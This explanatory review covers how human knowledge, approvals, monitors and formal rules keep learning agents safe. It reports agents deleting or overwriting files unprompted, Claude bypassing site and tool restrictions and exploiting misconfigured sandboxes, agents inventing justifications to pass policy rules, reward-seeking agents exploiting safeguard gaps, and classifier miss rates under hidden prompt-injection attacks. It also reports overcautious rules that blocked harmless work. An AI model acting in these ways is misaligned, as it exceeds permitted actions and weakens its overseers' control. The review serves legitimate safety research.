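Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor never acts unsafely. The agent infers from the advisor's behaviour which actions are safe, so an unsafe advisor can mislead it. If the advisor runs a red light once without crashing, the agent takes this as proof that running that light is safe, and may then run it whenever that seems advantageous.

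### Abstaining instead of asking

A mentor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm can only abstain or commit. It draws a trusted region around the most familiar input and always abstains outside that region. It divides the region into small cells and keeps committing in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful.

Suppose the reward can vary by at most 0.2 within a cell, and after several attempts the average reward there is −0.5, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.2. Adding the variation and the uncertainty to the average gives an upper estimate of −0.1 for the reward anywhere in the cell. Because this is negative, the agent abstains there from then on.

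The agent therefore learns from its own mistakes, whereas an agent with a mentor would ask first. The trusted region keeps those mistakes small enough to recover from. Its radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. If rewards can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, a bad commitment near the edge loses up to about 28 in reward, which the agent can make up over a million rounds.

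This is a weaker idea of catastrophe than a trap. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any particular loss becomes tolerable if the run is long enough. The algorithm also has to know the limit on how quickly rewards change, and its regret bound gets close to linear in high dimensions, as it does with a mentor. Abstaining is also not always as safe as the algorithm assumes. A program that sorts X-rays can leave a difficult one for a doctor, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't safely do nothing.

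### Mistaking the unfamiliar for the familiar

The distance rule can fail even with a perfect mentor. Suppose a car's representation of the road leaves out ice. A dry bend and an icy one then look almost identical to the car, so it doesn't ask and takes the icy bend at the speed the mentor chose for the dry one. If the representation instead includes the shapes of clouds, the car may ask about the same bend whenever the sky changes, which is safe but wastes the mentor's time.

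In the icy case, local generalisation does not hold for any reasonable L, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such assumption the agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is learnable. The algorithm does not need a value for L, which makes it easier to use, but the designers may therefore not know how much risk their threshold allows. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

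Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent depend on a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, not on a measure of distance. If every hypothesis leaves out ice, they have no reason to ask about it either.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to judge when they needed help. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot can still recover from its current state on its own. When the predicted chance of recovery falls below 50%, the robot asks a person to reset the scene. The learning algorithm also assigns a very low value to unrecoverable states, so the robot learns to avoid them.

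The person labels past states during each reset. A robot that has knocked a mug off the table cannot get it back, so every later state is unrecoverable too. The person only has to find when the mug fell, which takes about 17 labels for a run of 100,000 steps if each label halves the remaining search.

PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. But the robots asked for help after judging that they were already stuck. In some tasks they then kept moving at random for a while to collect more examples of unrecoverable states, and in a maze task they learned more slowly without this random movement. These states were irreversible only for the robot, since a person could undo them, for example by picking up the mug. Xie and colleagues warn that if the robot first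 meets such states late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as recoverable and delay the request for help.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested AI agents that use software. It removed information the agents needed for their tasks and gave them a way to ask for it. Leading models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Most of the drop therefore came from poor judgement about when to ask.

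Experience can make agents worse at judging when to ask for help. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks on a software interface that had changed since they last used it. When only the documentation listed the current fields, agents with no experience looked them up in every run. When a number had changed its meaning, they checked the documentation in 70% of runs. Agents with earlier experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid. They copied their previous request, which looked right because the task had not visibly changed. Searching documentation differs from asking a person, but both depend on the agent recognising that its old knowledge may no longer apply.

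An agent that asks only when it notices a risk would also miss most of the unsafe actions reported in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). The agent had not acknowledged any risk in 97% of these actions, and 75% of them were irreversible, including overwritten files and deleted data. In software engineering, agents recovered from 76% of their first mistakes whether or not they noticed them afterwards.

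Agents can learn to get better at asking for help. *HiL-Bench* rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking the questions it needed and avoiding unnecessary ones. The model improved at both asking and completing tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of work. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trained agents to consult a stronger model when each consultation had a price, and they learned to do so in only 4 to 9 of 24 types of situation. On one set of coding tasks, 53.5% of the consultations came at the final stage, just before the agent delivered its work. Advice at that stage can still improve the result, but it can't prevent harm the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

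## Operating limits and human approvals in deployed systems

When an agent runs a real building or works on someone's computer, its operators generally set limits in advance, keep a way to switch the agent off, or make it ask before it acts, rather than leaving it to decide when it needs help. Few operators have published detailed accounts of what happened next, and one of the fullest is about air conditioning.

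### A learning agent in charge of the chillers

Cooling buildings uses about a tenth of the world's electricity. Many large buildings have a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it round the building. Hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations normally set how many chillers run and what temperatures to aim for. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane gave most of these decisions to a learning agent at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

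The team had no accurate simulator, so the agent had to explore on the plants themselves. It chose new settings every five minutes and was penalized for the energy the plant used. Engineers and building managers gave it 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The limits on actions were easy to enforce because the program could discard any setting outside them. A limit on a reading, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, was harder because the reading depends on how the plant responds.

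The agent therefore used ten neural networks to predict the highest reading over the next 15 minutes. It added one standard deviation of their predictions to the average and discarded the action if the total was over the limit. Suppose the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the agent keeps the action as an option. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and the agent discards the action.

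In 95% of its decisions, the agent took the remaining action with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. In the other 5%, about 14 a day, it explored by choosing at random from the same list, favouring actions that looked promising and uncertain. All of these exploratory actions were within the limits if the predictions were right. The margin was narrow, which Luo and colleagues could accept because small violations of the limits on readings were tolerable. Fiedler and colleagues found even two standard deviations unreliable for SafeOpt, although disagreement between networks is a different measure of uncertainty.

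The old rules ran the plant by default as the fallback policy, and the agent could take over only after the plant's operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or had no permitted action left. The researchers and Trane could also turn the agent off whenever its recommendations worried them, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it. The building's own control system also checked every action and could change it.

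Each experiment lasted three months. The agent and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. It stayed within the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The experiments were too short to test the safeguards separately, so nobody knows which mattered.

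Published evidence has changed little since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two experiments, and notes that they were not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey excludes Google's data centres unless a public first-hand source establishes that a learning controller runs them. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there, but their results come only from the two buildings.

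### Limits that nobody had written down

The managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance, let alone as inequalities that a program could check. In their first list, some limits conflicted, so the agent had no permitted action. Some limits on readings were so tight that the old rules broke them too.

Other limits were false prohibitions, which the agent could not discover from its own experience. The team found them by comparing the agent with the older rule-based controller, which had several times taken actions that the agent would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. The team then worked with Trane to relax those limits. This comparison takes little effort, but it finds false prohibitions only on actions that the older controller takes.

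The old rules were less useful as a source of demonstrations. They always took the same action in the same circumstances, so the records contained little evidence about what other actions would do. The networks learned to ignore the action and predict from the state of the plant alone. They still predicted past data well, and the engineers caught the problem only by testing them against a few dozen relationships that experts knew to hold. For example, running two chillers when demand is low wastes energy. To fix one persistent case, the engineers trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules.

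Experts also had to decide how many chillers to run. To prevent wear, a chiller must not turn on and off more than once every two hours, but the agent's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team wrote rules for the number of chillers and left the remaining settings to the agent.

A limit on a reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. At times, the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main sensor, to which the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned that it could set a chiller to 47°F and still get a main reading of 45°F. Luo and colleagues consider this a useful discovery, which it is if the chiller's sensor had drifted. If the main sensor was wrong, the water would have been at 47°F with no violation recorded.

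### Approving almost everything

Users often have to decide whether it is safe for a software agent to run a command, change a file or contact another computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user by default to approve each command or file change. Users approve 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time.

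A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. To find out whether reviewers notice danger, an experimenter has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't readily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

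On these figures, an approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe, because users approve dangerous commands at almost the same rate as safe ones. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and users approve 97% of the safe ones. If they also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, an approved command still has a 0.89% chance of being dangerous, down from 1% before review. With the refusal rate seen after 50 prompts, the chance is 0.98%. If a blocker were trained on such records, as in HIRL, most of the dangerous commands in its training data would be labeled "safe".

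Many users stop reviewing individual commands as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data reported by the news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Robot operators in HIL-SERL also step in when something goes wrong, but they have some time to correct the robot, and a user may not have time to stop an agent from deleting a file.

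Users can also approve commands in advance by adding them to an allowlist. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they amounted to approving any command. An allowlist is a safe set, but unlike with SafeOpt's, a user can expand it without new evidence, perhaps just to stop the approval questions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

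### The operator in the test car

People lost concentration while supervising automation long before coding agents existed, sometimes with far worse results. In March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The person in the driver's seat had the same job as an overseer, although the test was not a reinforcement learning experiment.

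The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her or predicted her path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for its normal braking to prevent one. The designers had ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

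The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the company's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. She had no reprimands, and the company had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. Investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that usually works. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. It had also removed the second operator from its cars, so the remaining operator had more to do and nobody to notice if she looked away.

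The company also disabled the car's built-in Volvo automatic emergency braking, which did not need anyone's attention, whenever its own software was driving. It did this because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available during tests.

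We can't tell from this case how often human monitors fail. Investigators studied it because someone died, and if the operator had looked up and braked, it would have been an ordinary takeover. Operators could mark a takeover as critical on a tablet, but this was their own judgement, since nobody could observe whether a crash would otherwise have followed. The company's records list 37 other crashes and incidents over about 18 months, but not how many crashes operators prevented.

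The cooling experiments have the same gap, since a manager who turns off the agent never learns what it would have done next. The approval rates have it too, because a user who refuses a command seldom finds out whether it would have caused damage. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting dangerous commands, so that the number of dangers was known, but the danger in such a test is artificial.

### What replaces the prompts

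One alternative to asking for approval is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and computers an agent can reach. Like a simulator, it makes many mistakes recoverable, so the agent can try things without asking. But Anthropic points out that someone has to configure every new capability, and that a task that needs the network can't be fully isolated. Designers can also let agents take recoverable actions without approval outside a sandbox. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a further check, because version control keeps earlier copies. It also has a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as text search.

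In this mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions so the user doesn't have to. It does the same job as HIRL's blocker, but it is a language model that applies written criteria, with more than twenty default rules about what to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

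The classifier runs a quick check, then a slower one on whatever the first check flags. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised. The table gives the error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
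| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check reduces mistaken blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some work without meaning that it could overwrite the history.

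In the later experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it would have allowed. If 1% of commands are dangerous and a checker blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the safe ones, a command it allows has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, about an eighth of the risk left by the testers' approvals.

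But the miss rate depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, where the rate was 81%, partly because some risky changes fell into categories the classifier does not check. Ambiguous requests are harder for any reviewer to judge than clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier has to infer what the user has authorised. Anthropic says that the mode should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and that someone who does check every action may lose some safety by switching.

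Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also leaves out harm that the safety systems did not flag.

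The classifier was also tested on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

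OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar Auto-review mode, which passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material the agent read. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against an OpenAI model with full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without the classifier, so the test is a poor measure of how much the classifier added.

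An agent may also look for a way around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude bypassed restrictions on real websites and in its own tools. The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to a Korean summary of the findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The company thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But just as the building managers could not list every limit in advance, Anthropic expects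 ambiguous tasks in everyday use, so it relies on several layers of protection.

Cutting off access works whether or not the agent respects the limit, provided that engineers set up the barrier correctly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports searching records of recent evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited mistakes in how people configured some sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system.

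## How errors in human knowledge become unsafe behaviour

All these methods use human knowledge to decide what an agent may do, so a mistake in that knowledge can lead to unsafe actions. The harm depends on more than the size of the mistake. An agent may act so often that even a rare error is likely to occur eventually, or it may learn to prefer the actions that people wrongly permitted. It may also trust a source more than it should. If the rule itself is wrong, a safeguard that works perfectly will still enforce it.

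### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that at each step there is a probability e that a harmful action gets past the safeguard. For example, if the agent proposes something dangerous once in 100 steps and a checker misses a tenth of those proposals, e is 0.1%. The probability of getting through one step without such an error is 1 − e. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of getting through T steps is (1 − e)^T, so the probability of at least one error is

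1 − (1 − e)^T.

If the chance of an error is 0.1% at each step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is 63%. Lowering that to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps, and engineers would need about 300,000 test steps without an error to be 95% confident of that rate. This calculation covers only the first error, which in a copied policy can lead to others.

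The result changes if the errors depend on each other. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that the designers wrote the agent's one safety rule wrongly, and that a wrong rule permits harm at every step. The chance of any harm during the run is then 0.1%. If the steps fall into ten kinds of situation, each with its own rule, the chance is about 1%. But dependence can also raise the risk. If exactly one step in every run of 1,000 goes wrong, e is still 0.1% and harm is certain. The average number of harmful steps per run is one in all of these cases, so it is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

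A shared mistake can also make many agents fail at once. If 1,000 robots each take 1,000 steps, with an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each step, about 632 of them will fail. If they all rely on a single rule that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, probably none will fail, but if the rule is wrong they all will.

In practice, an agent's failures often cluster on the same tasks. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on 47 tasks governed by a written procedure, running each task five times. One agent, GPT-5.4 mini, succeeded in 72% of single runs. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, it would have succeeded in all five runs on about 19% of tasks. It did so on 62%, and failed all five runs on another 19%. Adding a shield cut the number of tasks with mixed results from nine to four, but the number it always failed fell only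 from nine to seven. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the shield was better at removing occasional slips than persistent misunderstandings.

### Why an accurate safeguard can still fail

If a safeguard permits 1,000 options and 10 of them are unsafe, an agent that chooses at random picks an unsafe one 1% of the time. An agent that maximises reward picks an unsafe one every time if the unsafe options give the highest reward. Unsafe options often give high rewards because precautions take time and energy. For example, the shortest route for Könighofer and colleagues' drone ran close to the buildings.

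The danger grows as the agent searches more thoroughly. If the ten unsafe options give the highest rewards, an agent that tries ten options at random and keeps the best one has about a 10% chance of ending up with an unsafe one. The chance rises to 65% if it tries 100 options, and an agent that tries every option always ends up with an unsafe one. The same safeguard therefore becomes less effective as the agent gets better at learning. This is how the *Road Runner* agent learned to exploit a death that its blocker did not recognise.

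Average accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard for this reason. Someone who checks a random sample of the permitted options will find that 99% are safe. But the rate of harm is

Σ π(a) u(a),

where π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, and u(a) is 1 if the action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The check weights every option equally, while the agent puts more and more weight on whatever pays. If engineers find and remove nine of the ten unsafe options, the share that is safe rises to about 99.9%, yet an agent that prefers the remaining one does as much harm as before. A more informative test would train a reward-seeking agent against the safeguard in a simulator and count what gets through.

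Anand and colleagues found a check with this kind of gap in SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow procedures. In one part, an agent must look up a patient's details, including whether their insurance is valid, and then register the patient with the results. The scoring program checked only the registration tool's output, and the simulated tool gave the correct output whatever the agent entered. One unshielded model, Qwen3, had entered details that did not match the lookups in 68% of the runs that the program counted as successes. Anand and colleagues did not train the agents on this score, but training on it would not reward an agent for using the lookup results.

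If a rule depends on information the agent reports, the agent can gain permission by making that information up. In another MENTOR example, a travel manual allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason. The MENTOR shield takes the reason from the user's original request, so the agent can't supply its own.

### Advice that deserves less trust

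If an agent knows that its teacher is sometimes wrong, it can give the advice less weight. Researchers have tested how well this works by corrupting advice on purpose. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, had a simulated teacher label an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Advise gives the probability that it is a good action as

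C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

If an agent assumes that its teacher is correct 80% of the time, two more "right" labels than "wrong" make it 94% confident that an action is right. If the teacher is really correct only 55% of the time, the agent should be 60% confident, so it is treating weak evidence as near certainty.

*Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning* compared Advise with three methods that turn each label into a reward or penalty, using tiny versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*. Those three methods had been tuned for perfect feedback. A score of 0 matches learning with no feedback. With perfect feedback after every action in *Pac-Man*, the three methods scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and Advise scored 0.77. When only 55% of the labels were correct, the three methods scored −0.33, −0.47 and −2.87, so their agents would have done better with no teacher. Advise,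 which was given the correct value of C, the probability that a label is right, scored −0.01.

Griffith and colleagues then tested Advise with wrong values of C, using labels that were 80% correct and covered half the actions. With C set to 55%, Advise learned about as slowly as an agent without a teacher, but setting C to 100% made it learn faster than the true value did. The researchers recommend slightly overestimating C but warn that overestimates can lead to worse policies when feedback is rare.

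That recommendation would be dangerous where a mistake can be fatal. In these games, the agent loses points and starts again after a mistake. Because the teacher's errors are independent, taking the majority of five labels cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But the teacher labels an action only after the agent has taken it, so the agent has to survive the action five times to collect five labels.

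Later experiments on corrupted advice broadly agree. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), agents that learned only from binary feedback learned the task at error rates below 50% and failed at 50%, where the labels carry no information. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that giving advice more often barely helped, and that more advice from an unreliable teacher slightly reduced the reward. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning with up to 40% of the feedback wrong.

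An agent can also estimate a teacher's reliability as it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulated eight trainers whose labels were between 20% and 90% correct. Estimating each trainer's reliability gave better results than assuming a fixed figure for all. If an agent knows that a trainer is always wrong, that trainer is as useful to it as one who is always right.

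A single reliability figure is not enough if a teacher is always wrong about the same things. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) give the example of a person who does not know how far a robot's joints can bend. The person's advice may be good in general but consistently bad near the joint limits, where asking again would not correct it.

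The REPaIR method estimates how much to trust a teacher's label for each state and action. It finds the highest total reward from any episode in which the agent took that action in that state and the teacher gave that label, then rescales it so that the worst total seen is 0 and the best is 1. Suppose totals have ranged from −50 to 100. If the best episode containing an action labelled "right" earned 85, the trust is 0.9 and REPaIR keeps the label. If that episode earned −45, the trust is about 0.03 and, with the settings used for Advise, REPaIR changes the label to "wrong".

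REPaIR, which estimates how reliable feedback is, was added to three learning methods in a simulated sorting task where the feedback was correct in 0% to 100% of states. Each result was compared with the original method at ten levels of trust in the feedback. When the feedback was correct in 40% of states, REPaIR beat all ten levels for two of the methods and eight of ten for the third. When the feedback was perfect, REPaIR did worse than five or six of the ten levels for two methods, because it sometimes treated correct feedback as unreliable. Estimating reliability therefore helps most when the teacher's accuracy is unknown.

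REPaIR was also tested on a robot arm learning to grasp a cup. The feedback came from a camera system whose view the arm sometimes blocked. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with only five runs per method, the differences were not statistically significant.

REPaIR can correct a teacher only because it has a second source of information, a reward function that the designers know to be right. It also learns that advice was bad by acting on it and seeing the results. Pronovost and colleagues' 2026 tests with unreliable overseers had the same limit, since a failure only ended the attempt. If an agent could enter a trap, someone has to establish beforehand how reliable the source is. If they overestimate its reliability, the consequences resemble those in the SafeOpt tests with a norm bound that was too low, or in the shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact.

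### Rules that mean something else

A formal rule states exactly what the shield will enforce, but that may not be what the rule's author meant. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for such rules. The project began after two of them attended a research talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

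Students on a logic course got 47% of their answers wrong when translating English sentences into LTL, and researchers who had used LTL before got 28% wrong. Both groups did better at translating LTL into English, with error rates of about 23% for the students and 15% for the researchers. Shield designers mostly have to do the harder task of writing the rule in LTL.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always", as people often do in ordinary speech. Suppose an engineer wants a tank's valve to be closed whenever the tank holds more than 93 litres. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, so a shield built from it would let the agent open the valve at any level after that.

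A second person who reviews the formula can also make mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can refer to measured quantities and times. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

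Participants were usually right about rules that worked, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, whereas a safety check requires looking for a plan that loses. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. The task was new to everyone and the stakes were a few dollars, so trained reviewers with more to lose might do better.

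Language models can now write the rules, and they make some of the same mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of first attempts were correct. These models, which included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest.

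One requirement allowed an operator to override a system manually except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula permitted manual override whenever neither condition held. It did not forbid override when either condition held, so a system that allowed it then would still satisfy the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 cases in which a formula could remain true while the system violated the requirement, and 32 in which the model had left out part of the requirement.

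Software can check that a formula is well formed, but not that it expresses what someone meant. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested a specialised translation system on requirements that depended on context. Of the system's formulas, 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so more than half passed the automatic checks with the wrong meaning.

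Rules in simpler languages can be too narrow or too broad. In *AgentSpec* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for three kinds of agent from written guidelines, along with some examples of risky behaviour for two of them. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. They missed some because the model had listed only the sensitive files that appeared in its examples, so the agent could delete a similar file. In driving, the rules prevented five of eight violations. One rule was supposed to limit speed in fog or rain, but it applied only to the fast lane.

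*AgentSpec* reports that the rules for household robots stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also calls this figure the precision and gives a recall of 70.96%. If those terms have their usual meaning, the rules caught only about 71% of the dangers. They also blocked some safe actions. Given a vague instruction about spills, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to translate whole manuals into LTL. In their main tests, the resulting shields made every agent more reliable, but the benefit depended on which model wrote the rules. In one set of tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Opus 5, and on 34% with rules written by the weaker Claude Sonnet. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on 45%. Succeeding in all five runs is harder than succeeding in all three, so Sonnet's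 rules may have been worse than none, though with 47 tasks the difference could be chance.

People could judge examples instead of writing formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels sample behaviours as acceptable or not, and the program discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. If each label halves the candidates, 20 labels are enough to pick one formula out of a million. But the method assumes the person is always right, so one wrong label discards the correct formula. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in 20 is 64%.

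### The pressure to loosen a safeguard

Where wrongly allowing an action could be fatal, designers should accept wrongly blocking many safe ones to avoid it. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe action, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. At that threshold, 999 blocks out of 1,000 can be mistaken even though the safeguard is set correctly, so the people who work with it will mostly see it block safe actions.

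*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which formal monitors caught most attacks on software agents but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks and the monitors caught 95% of them, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. An operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms has an obvious reason to make the monitor less sensitive, and the reason to leave it alone is harder to see because the accident it might prevent has not happened.

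Blocking unsafe actions can also leave tasks unfinished. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, enforcement has stopped up to 94% of individual unsafe actions, while agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Anand and colleagues saw that this happened partly because blocked agents often repeated the same request. Their shield also suggests a permitted next step, which reduces the need to loosen the rule. In *AgentSpec*, rules written by people stopped every hazardous household task and reduced the completion of safe tasks only from 58.62% to 54.26%, so a well-targeted rule need not prevent much safe work.

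An overcautious rule can be dangerous, so designers can't assume that the most restrictive rule is the safest. One of the driving rules that o1 wrote made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, which could cause a crash in traffic.

Some loosening is therefore justified, but lowering a general threshold permits many new actions at once, and a reward-seeking agent will find any that are unsafe and increase its reward. Relaxing one limit using evidence about specific actions is safer, as when the engineers at the cooling plants used the older controller's records. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates part of this process by weakening a rule only when the shield would otherwise prevent the agent from finishing its task. This keeps the change small, but a person still has to judge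 whether the weaker rule prevents the accident.

### When a second source helps

If two checkers must both approve an action, and each independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% get past both. But if 8% of dangerous actions are of a kind that neither checker can recognise, adding the second checker only reduces the share missed from 10% to just over 8%.

The same condition applies when an agent combines its own experience with advice. Griffith and colleagues multiply the probabilities from each. If each source favours an action by 4 to 1, or 80%, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. This is correct if the two sources err independently, whichever action is right. If the teacher and the agent both rely on the same faulty sensor, the advice adds nothing and the probability should stay at 80%.

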